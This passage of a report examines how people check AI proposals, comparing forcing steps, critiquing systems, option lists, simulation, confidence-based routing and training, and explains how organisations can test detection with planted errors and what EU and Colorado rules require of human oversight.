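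The forcing steps did not improve accuracy over all the meals, which suggests that people also turned down more good advice. Since the AI was right for three-quarters of the meals, the share of right answers on those meals would have fallen from about 72% to about 67%. This loss matters more when the AI is rarely wrong. If it had been wrong for only one meal in twenty and people had behaved the same way, a forcing step would have added about 10 right answers per 1,000 meals where the AI was wrong and lost about 48 where it was right. The step would then be worthwhile only if a mistake on a flawed proposal were at least about five times as serious as a mistake on a sound one.

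Participants rated the task as no more difficult with a forcing step than without one, but they found the system more complex. These ratings may not reflect the full burden. A 30-second wait is a long delay when a session of 26 meals took 15 minutes on average, or about 35 seconds per meal.

Buçinca and colleagues found that the steps also helped participants who said they enjoy tasks that require hard thinking more than they helped the others. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy such tasks got the whole replacement right 11% of the time with a forcing step and 2% without. Among the rest, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant difference.

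#### Radiologists who diagnose before they see the AI

A study of experts working in their own field found a smaller effect. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the flags and could then revise it.

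| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Right when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |
| X-rays for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two rows on accuracy cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the researchers had to use the majority view of other radiologists as the correct answer. Each finding is either present or absent, so these rows also give detection and false rejection rates. Radiologists who diagnosed first rejected 66% of the AI's wrong judgements and 6% of its right ones, compared with 62% and 4% for the others. The detection rate minus the false rejection rate was therefore 60 points for those who diagnosed first and 58 for the others, a difference well within the margin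 of error. Diagnosing first seems to have made radiologists more willing to overrule the AI, but not much better at judging when to do so.

The order made almost no difference for findings that need immediate treatment. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists already put more effort into those. If so, a forcing step would help least where a missed error does the most harm.

Radiologists who had committed themselves to a diagnosis revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, and only 5% of those on which the AI disagreed with them. Their final diagnoses were therefore nearly the same as if they had worked without the AI. Committing first protects people from bad advice by making them ignore most advice, including good advice. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the AI alone was slightly more accurate than either group.

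When radiologists who saw the AI's flags at once spotted a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they also wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% in the other group. Both figures are very uncertain, but a disagreement with the AI can be useful if it prompts another check.

Solving first can add time in other tasks, even though the two groups of radiologists took similar amounts of time. Both groups had to examine the X-ray and answer the same 33 questions, so the flags replaced little of their work. A complete proposal can save the operator from searching for a solution, but not if they have to solve the problem first. In the earlier illustration, solving and then checking would take about eight minutes in every case, compared with an average of 2.75 minutes for checking alone.

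The heart-sound trial also found no benefit when physicians judged first. The evidence for judging first therefore comes mainly from non-experts choosing ingredients and is weakest for the professionals who might have to do it.

#### Discussing the problem before or after the AI answers

A group can also form its own view before consulting a computer. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 46 students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that answered 13 of them correctly. Twenty-two students worked individually with the chatbot, and the others formed six groups of four. Everyone first answered each puzzle alone. Some groups then discussed the puzzle before seeing the chatbot's answer, and others saw the answer first.

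The chatbot improved the results of both individuals and groups, and it helped weak performers more than strong ones. Groups relied on it less than individuals did. Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with other people improved performance more than the chatbot did. The experiment had only six groups, so it could hardly show whether it matters who goes first.

In Skitka's flight task, by contrast, a second person did not help. One possible reason is that the students in the puzzle experiment had each committed to an answer before they talked, so they had something to disagree about, while the co-pilots only shared the job of watching. But discussion takes a lot of time, since a group of four that spends three minutes on a puzzle uses twelve person-minutes.

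### A computer that criticises the person's solution

A critiquing system reverses the usual roles, so the person works out a solution and the computer comments only when it detects a problem. On the grid, an operator would enter a plan to open a breaker, and the software would warn if this would overload another line. The computer never proposes its own plan, so the operator can't accept one without thinking.

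Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested this arrangement in 1999 with technologists from hospital blood banks. The technologists had to identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could react with a transfusion, using test reactions to rule out one antibody after another. The software monitored these steps and warned them when, for example, they ruled out an antibody that the test results did not exclude.

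Technologists who used the critic made fewer wrong identifications than those who worked without it. On a case that the critic's knowledge did not fully cover, they did no worse than the others. By contrast, the pilots who received a route automatically did worse when the computer's knowledge was incomplete. The technologists had already examined the test results themselves, so they could still reach the right answer when the critic could not help.

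The drawback of a critic is that the operator still does all the work of solving. In an invented example, an operator takes six minutes to solve a case and gets 4% wrong, and a critic catches three-quarters of the mistakes. If the operator corrects every mistake the critic catches, 1% of cases end in an error. In the earlier illustration, checking a proposal took two minutes, less than half as long, but left errors in 2.5% of cases. A critic therefore suits an organisation that wants fewer errors and can accept its current workload.

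False warnings add to that workload, and people may stop reading warnings if most are wrong. A critic can also mislead when it gives no warning. A critic with the same knowledge as the flight-planning computer would not have warned a pilot who drew a route between the two storms, and if the pilot took the lack of a warning as approval, that would be an omission error.

### Several options with reasons for and against

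Showing several options is a compromise between giving people a finished plan and leaving them to find one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, the tool at the Dutch operator TenneT, as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator. Its design follows evaluative AI, in which the computer gives evidence for and against a range of options without recommending one. It searches for switching strategies that are good on several criteria and also differ from one another, since otherwise the list might contain several versions of the same idea.

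In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) built a program that can be set to favour either switching or paying power stations to change their output. In a simulation of one difficult summer day, it produced three plans that all removed the overloads: one with switching only, one with changes to power stations only, and one with both. The mixed plan needed about 60% less change in power stations' output than the plan without switching, and about 80% fewer switching operations than the switching-only plan. Seeing all three lets an operator weigh payments to power stations against the amount of switching, whereas an operator who sees only the switching-only plan may never learn that the others exist.

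Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that evidence for and against each option reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. TenneT considered the tool useful enough to put in its control room, but that doesn't prove the design achieves this aim. Operators might choose the same strategies, or make the same mistakes, without it.

Some pilots accepted the computer's poor route around the storms even though they had worked out alternatives. In that experiment, however, the computer had put its own choice first, which evaluative AI is meant to avoid. The options may also all share a flaw that comparing them won't reveal, such as relying on outdated grid data.

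Comparing options also takes time. If each option takes two minutes to check, checking three takes six minutes, as long as solving the problem unaided took in the earlier illustration. That is acceptable in the evening, when TenneT's operators plan the next day, but much less acceptable when a line is about to overload.

### Testing the proposal by simulation

Software can do some of the checking in seconds. Fuxjäger and colleagues also describe an assistant for live operation. When it predicts an overload, it searches for actions and shows the operator a ranked list in less than three seconds. The operator can test each action with a power-flow calculation and check whether the grid would then survive the loss of any one further element. E.ON's staff did not run this second check on the night of the 2006 disturbance.

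The operator learns less from the test if the AI used the same calculation to find the action. An action that removed the overload in the AI's simulation will remove it again in a second run with the same data. A second run is more informative if it uses different software, newer data or different assumptions about the future.

Fuxjäger and colleagues tried the last of these. They used their program to plan switching actions for a simulated grid of 118 substations, then changed the weather the plans had assumed. All wind farms produced 10% more than forecast in one altered version and 10% less in another. In two other versions, wind power was 25% higher in one half of the grid and 25% lower in the other half. More than three-quarters of the switching actions still reduced overloads compared with doing nothing. But a few made them much worse, and the researchers call the possible results disastrous.

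Such a test can therefore expose a plan that works only if the forecast is right. The pilots' flight-planning software had this weakness, and a second calculation with larger storms might have shown that the gap between them could close. The test adds little work for the operator if the computer runs it on every proposal and reports only the ones that fail.

However, it can produce false rejections. Almost any plan will fail in some imaginable weather, so an operator who rejected every plan that failed once would reject many good ones. The researchers acknowledge that they chose their four scenarios arbitrarily, and an operator would have to decide which scenarios are likely enough to worry about. They tested only the program's actions, not operators, so their results do not show whether people would use the warnings well.

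Varying the forecast in a simulation would not reveal a maintenance crew missing from the data, so a check that relies on simulation also needs a person or another data source to find what the model leaves out.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

If human checks are most useful when the AI is unsure, an organisation can let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a person. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out how confident the AI should be before it decides alone in fact-checking. In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and could look things up. They also saw the language model GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They earned more for accurate answers and learned after each one whether they had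 been right.

The researchers calibrated the probabilities by comparing the model's raw scores with the known answers and correcting the scores to match, so about 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% were true.

Let x be the calibrated probability that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of such statements that people judge correctly when they see x. A computer that always picks the more likely answer is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The computer should therefore decide alone when

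max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and a person should decide otherwise. At x = 50%, the computer can only guess, so it is right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 33% or above 69%, the computer did better.

Participants could see the AI's probability and could have matched its accuracy by always picking the more likely answer, but they gave too much weight to their own evidence. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's information roughly the weight it deserved, so the problem was overconfidence in themselves more than distrust of the AI.

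People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it put the chances at 50%. This was a sensible way to divide their time and made their own evidence only slightly less precise, but it meant that they looked least carefully at the cases in which the AI was confidently wrong.

The table gives the accuracy that the researchers estimated from the first stage for different ways of dividing the work.

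| Arrangement | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| People decide without seeing the AI's probabilities | 67.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probabilities | 73.5% |
| The AI decides the confident cases, and people decide the rest without its probabilities | 74.8% |
| The AI decides the confident cases, and people decide the rest with its probabilities | 75.1% |

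In a second stage with new participants, the researchers tested all of these arrangements except the AI alone. The results were within 1.6 percentage points of the estimates. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the other cases made no detectable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases well between people and the AI, rather than from having both work on the same case.

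When a person has to decide every case, the display can be simple. People did about as well with three levels of probability as with the exact figure, so a three-level display would suit an operator who has only seconds to read it.

#### What routing would do for checking proposals

Routing saves more work than any other arrangement here, because people never see most of the proposals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 proposals are flawed, and that 40 of the flawed ones are among the 200 in which the system is least confident. Operators who check all 1,000 for two minutes each and catch 60% of the flaws spend about 33 hours and miss 20. If they check only those 200, they spend less than seven hours and miss 26, including ten in proposals that nobody checked.

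The operators may do better than that, because flaws now make up a fifth of the proposals they see instead of a twentieth, and people tend to miss things less often when those things are more common. If the detection rate rose to 75%, 20 flaws would go undetected, no more than when the operators checked everything. They would also reject far fewer sound proposals, since they would see only 160 instead of 950.

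All of this depends on the system's confidence ratings being accurate. If proposals rated 90% certain are right only 70% of the time, three in ten of them are wrong and nobody checks them. An organisation can recalibrate the system using recent cases whose right answers are now known. This works if performance changes slowly, but not right after a sudden change, because the right answers to cases since the change aren't known yet.

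A system's confidence can also be accurate on average but wrong for a particular kind of case. A grid system might be right 99% of the time when it is confident, but far less often on days when someone has forgotten to enter an outage. Its confidence wouldn't drop on those days, because the outage isn't in its data. The proposal would go straight to the breaker, and an operator who might have heard about the outage from the maintenance crew would never see it.

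Fact-checking is also simpler than most work with proposals. A statement is either true or false, so a low probability for one answer points to the other, but if the system has low confidence in a switching plan, someone still has to find a better one. The accuracy figures count every mistake as equally serious, though the method allows for other measures. A grid operator would presumably want one that sends an action to a person if a mistake could black out a city, however confident the system is.

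The best division of work also changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o on this task, people should judge a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements. The best arrangement would then be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

### Warnings, training and added friction

A warning takes the least effort to add. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies already tell users that their chatbots make mistakes and that they should check the answers, but give them almost no way to do so. Skitka's students received a general warning and still followed two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions. More specific warnings may not work much better. In the meal experiment, some of the people who saw the AI's proposal immediately also saw a message giving the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was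 low, but they did not do significantly better than those who saw no message.

People may learn more from seeing a system fail than from being told that it can. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who managed a simulated process-control system, using an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do about them. During training, the aid failed for some participants but not for others. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information participants looked at before following a recommendation.

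Participants who had experienced failures checked more, but many still did not check everything they needed to. Those who followed a wrong recommendation tended to have checked little. These results fit the view that people often miss errors because they don't look, and they suggest that practice with failures can make people check more. However, the study was small and measured people soon after their training. A grid operator may see months of sound proposals between a training session and the next flawed one, and the habit of checking could fade in that time.

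If training works, it also continues to slow operators down, because they check more and so take longer over every proposal, including the sound ones. It could also make them reject more sound proposals. An experiment on training would need to include sound proposals to test this.

The evidence for general training in how AI works is weaker. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, planted errors misled physicians who had already had AI training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped a little, but it clearly did not make the physicians safe from such errors. Such courses typically teach what kinds of mistakes language models make, but they don't give doctors more time to look for mistakes or a better way to find the one in the current case.

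Mitchell and colleagues propose several further measures for people who supervise AI agents. Developers would add deliberate pauses or extra steps at important points in the agent's work. Employers would train people to notice when they are tired, rotate them between jobs, and have them keep practising the skills they need. These proposals follow from research on attention and skill, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test them.

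In other experimental work, crowdworkers who had to supply a correct figure whenever they rejected one accepted more wrong figures, so adding work to rejection can make checking worse. Adding work to approval should at least make people less inclined to accept. For example, the grid system could require the operator to enter the time of the last call with the maintenance crew before approving an action, which would also direct attention to something the simulation leaves out. But if operators have to do this fifty times a day, they may soon type in any time the system accepts. An extra step is more likely to keep its effect if it appears only for the few proposals where a mistake would be serious.

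The table compares the arrangements with checking a single proposal that the person sees at once.

| Arrangement | Effect on catching errors | Added effort | Under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person solves first, then sees the proposal | Clear gain for crowdworkers (Buçinca and colleagues), little or none for radiologists (Fogliato and colleagues); more sound advice rejected | High: the person solves every case | Poor |
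| Short wait, or proposal only on request | Similar gain for crowdworkers; untested on experts in these studies | Low to moderate | Poor for a wait, fair for a request |
| Group discussion | Better answers to logic puzzles (Natali and colleagues) | Very high: several people's time | Poor |
| Computer as critic | Fewer errors among blood-bank technologists | High: the person solves every case | Only if there is time to solve unaided |
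| Several options with evidence | No measured effect | Moderate to high: each option needs a check | Poor; suits planning ahead |
| Simulation of the proposal | Exposes overloads and dependence on the forecast, but nothing missing from the model | Low if the computer runs it automatically | Good |
| Only doubtful cases go to people | Best overall accuracy in fact-checking (Agarwal and colleagues); confident mistakes go unchecked | Less than none: fewer cases to check | Good if confidence is calibrated |
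| Training with experienced failures | More checking, though still incomplete | Training time, then longer checks | Fair; people may drop the habit when busy |
| General warnings | No clear effect | Very low | Good, but of little use |

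## How can an organisation show that its human check works?

An organisation that adopts one of these arrangements still has to find out whether its own staff catch flawed proposals. It probably logs how many proposals staff approve, how many they edit and who signed each one. It can't calculate a detection rate from these records because they don't show which proposals were flawed.

### Approvals, edits and signatures

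In this invented example, two control rooms each receive 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are flawed.

| | Control room A | Control room B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 950 | 950 |
| Flawed proposals rejected | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 5 of 950 | 45 of 950 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% |

Both have an approval rate of 95%, although one room catches nine times as many flaws as the other.

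Edit rates are just as ambiguous. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that few edits can mean either that the AI is accurate or that people aren't looking closely. A disagreement between a person and the AI also doesn't by itself show which of them was wrong. In a study they cite of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and human staff were the humans' mistakes. Counting every discrepancy as an AI error would have given almost twice the true number.

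A signature shows who took responsibility and when. If the log shows that someone approved a complicated plan two seconds after opening it, they can't have checked it properly. But a long interval doesn't prove that they did, since they may have been doing something else.

An organisation could instead ask experts to re-examine a random sample of approved proposals. This would expose control room B, where a sample of 100 would contain about five flaws. The same size sample from control room A would contain only half a flaw on average, so the audit would need to be much larger to measure the detection rate well. The experts may also miss the same flaws as the operators. Planted errors avoid both problems, because the researchers know where the flaws are and can decide how many to include.

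### Designing the test

An organisation can start with silent deployment. Poursoltan and colleagues describe this as running the AI on real cases and logging its output while staff work as usual without seeing it. On the grid, engineers could later compare the logged switching actions with what the operators did and what happened on the lines. This would show how often and in what ways the proposals are flawed, and how often operators make errors unaided. The earlier error formula uses both rates, and a test with planted errors can supply the other two, the detection rate and the false rejection rate.

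The planted errors should resemble the flaws found during the silent period and occur in similar proportions. Some should depend on information outside the system, such as the presence of a maintenance crew that nobody recorded. Operators need a fair chance to find these flaws, so someone has to play the crew and answer when they call. Before the test, other experts should confirm which proposals are flawed and which are sound, so that the organisation can tell correct rejections from false ones.

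Next, the organisation randomly assigns some operators to check proposals and others to solve the same cases unaided. Both groups should have the usual alarms, phone calls and time limits, because complacency appears mainly when people have other things to do. Operators should know that the test includes errors, but not how many or when.

The organisation should measure workload in the same sessions as errors, because workload ratings can also fall when people check less. It can use the NASA-TLX and record the total time per case, including time spent redoing rejected cases. The most useful comparison is the number of harmful actions per 100 cases in each group.

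Finally, the organisation should repeat the test after several months of use, with new errors that staff haven't heard about from colleagues. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure. In his research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and people then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. The best comparison group for the later test is operators who haven't yet received the tool.

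### How much can 40 planted errors show?

If operators catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the detection rate is 75%. However, another 40 errors might have given a different result. One common method, the Wilson interval, includes every true detection rate D for which a result of 75% would not be surprising:

|0.75 − D| ≤ 1.96 × √(D(1 − D)/40)

The 95% interval for the share of flaws caught is about 60% to 86%, so the operators may miss between 14% and 40% of flaws. If the control room receives 200 flawed proposals a year, they would miss between 28 and 80 of them.

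Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side would take roughly 290 planted errors. Even a perfect score on 40 planted errors would leave some doubt, because operators who miss one error in 14 would still catch all 40 about one time in twenty.

The calculation also assumes that the 40 results are independent. If ten operators each check four flawed proposals, a careless operator may miss all four. The 40 results then contain about as much information as

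40 / (1 + (4 − 1) × r)

independent ones, where r is the correlation between one operator's results. With a correlation of 0.2, the 40 errors count as only 25, and the interval widens to about 56% to 88%.

The organisation should also report how often operators catch each kind of flaw, since a good average can hide a failure to catch missing outages. This requires planting more errors of each kind.

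### Rare errors need long tests

Realistic tests are slow because real flaws may be rare. If one proposal in 100 is flawed, a test needs 4,000 proposals to include 40 flawed ones. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 133 hours. If half of the proposals were flawed, 80 would be enough, and checking them would take less than three hours. But people tend to miss more flaws when they are rare, so the shorter test would probably overestimate the detection rate.

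One compromise is to compare two display designs in a test with frequent errors, and to estimate how many flaws get through at work in a test with rare errors. The first test relies on the better design also being better when errors are rare. The second test could check this for the design the organisation chooses.

The long test becomes more practical if many people share it. Forty operators could each check 100 proposals during their regular simulator training, with an average of one planted error per operator. Each operator would need a little over three hours, and the results would be nearly independent. Some sessions should contain no errors and others two or more, so operators can't relax after finding one.

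### Simulators and live systems

A planted error in a live control room could do harm. Software would have to block the flawed action after the operator approved it, and if the block failed, a breaker would open. Even if the block worked, an operator investigating the false problem may overlook a real one. These tests therefore belong in simulators, where an organisation can also replay difficult days from the past.

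Planting errors in live work can be reasonable when missing one does no harm, as in airport security. In a method called threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that the weapon was not real. If the screener misses it, nothing dangerous gets through, because the weapon was never in the bag. A hospital could do something similar with AI-drafted letters if its software reliably stopped the letters with planted errors from being sent, though the exercise would still take up doctors' time.

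In a simulator, operators know that someone is watching and may check more carefully than usual. An organisation can look for this by comparing checking times in the simulator with logs from ordinary work. If operators spend two minutes on a proposal in the simulator but 30 seconds in the control room, the detection rate from the simulator probably overstates how many flaws they catch at work.

### A European test protocol

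AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control, has developed an evaluation protocol with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on the EU's research website, describes simulators for electricity (Grid2Op), railways (Flatland) and air traffic (BlueSky). A shared platform shows operators the AI's recommendations and includes procedures for assessing their workload, trust and experience of using the system.

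The workload measures are directly relevant to whether AI proposals make the job easier. Measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring detection, as the chest X-ray experiment showed. The protocol's users would also need to measure how often operators detect wrong proposals and how often they reject correct ones to find out whether the human check works.

The project's simulators could support such a test because they include programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures. The project uses these programs to measure how well the AI withstands disturbances and recovers. Researchers could adapt them so that the AI recommends an action based on false data while the operator has another source that reveals the problem. They could then use the robustness indicators to assess the AI's performance and the operator's decision to assess whether the human check adds protection.

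### What European rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system recommends decisions.

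The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI safety components used in running critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. A tool that recommends switching actions may qualify, depending on whether it protects the grid or people from harm or mainly reduces costs.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

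Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require planted errors. There is little evidence that general warnings help people catch errors, though a provider might try to satisfy the part on automation bias with a warning or a training slide. A test showing that operators catch flawed recommendations would be much better evidence of effective oversight. The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, where two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification may help more than shared monitoring did in Skitka's flight task.

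The second issue of the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) *Concept Paper*, published in 2024, gives guidance on machine learning. It places AI that helps a pilot or controller choose an action at level 1B, where the person still makes the decision. At level 2, the system also makes and carries out decisions under a person's direction or supervision. A tool that proposes a new route for a controller to approve would therefore normally be at level 1B.

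EASA's guidance also covers how the system should explain its output to its users. A useful explanation of a proposed route would help the controller find a conflict or a wrong altitude. A developer could test this by planting those flaws in routes, which would give stronger evidence than a controller's statement that the explanation was clear.

### Colorado's evidence of human review

Colorado's rules of November 2026 specify more fully what counts as evidence of a real review. They implement a state law on automated decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care, so they would not apply to a switching action on the grid.

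The law covers AI that materially influences such a decision. Staney (2026), quoting the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that the rules presume this influence if the employer reviewed an AI score, ranking or recommendation before or during the decision. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding did "an independent review or analysis of substantial information" other than the AI's output. The evidence can also cover whether that person had the time, authority and expertise to conduct their own review.

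In an example in the rules, a hiring manager sees each candidate's AI score but also reads work samples and interviews everyone. The employer can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of that review, but it could not if the manager simply hired the AI's top-ranked candidate.

If an employer fails to rebut the presumption, the law's duties apply, including notices to applicants and, in some cases, a human review of a rejection. The employer has not necessarily broken the law. The evidence therefore helps decide whether the law covers the AI tool, but not whether the manager catches the tool's mistakes.

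These conditions make a careful check possible, but people can still miss errors even when they have time, authority and expertise. California's rules have a similar limitation. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they count a person as involved if that person can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

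Colorado also accepts evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the AI's output. This shows that people sometimes overrule the AI, but not that they overrule it when it is wrong. Each control room in the earlier example overruled 50 proposals, but in one room 45 of the 50 were sound.

The rules also bar AI from assisting with a human review requested by a rejected applicant, and this requirement could produce better evidence. An employer could record how often these unaided reviews reverse a decision that followed the AI's advice. The figure would be incomplete, because it would cover only rejected applicants who asked for a review. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, companies can also decline a review that is not commercially reasonable, but must support the refusal with specific evidence.

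The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The state adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, but they become final 20 days after publication. Enforcement may start later, because the AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion to block it, and that xAI had not yet filed that motion in late November.
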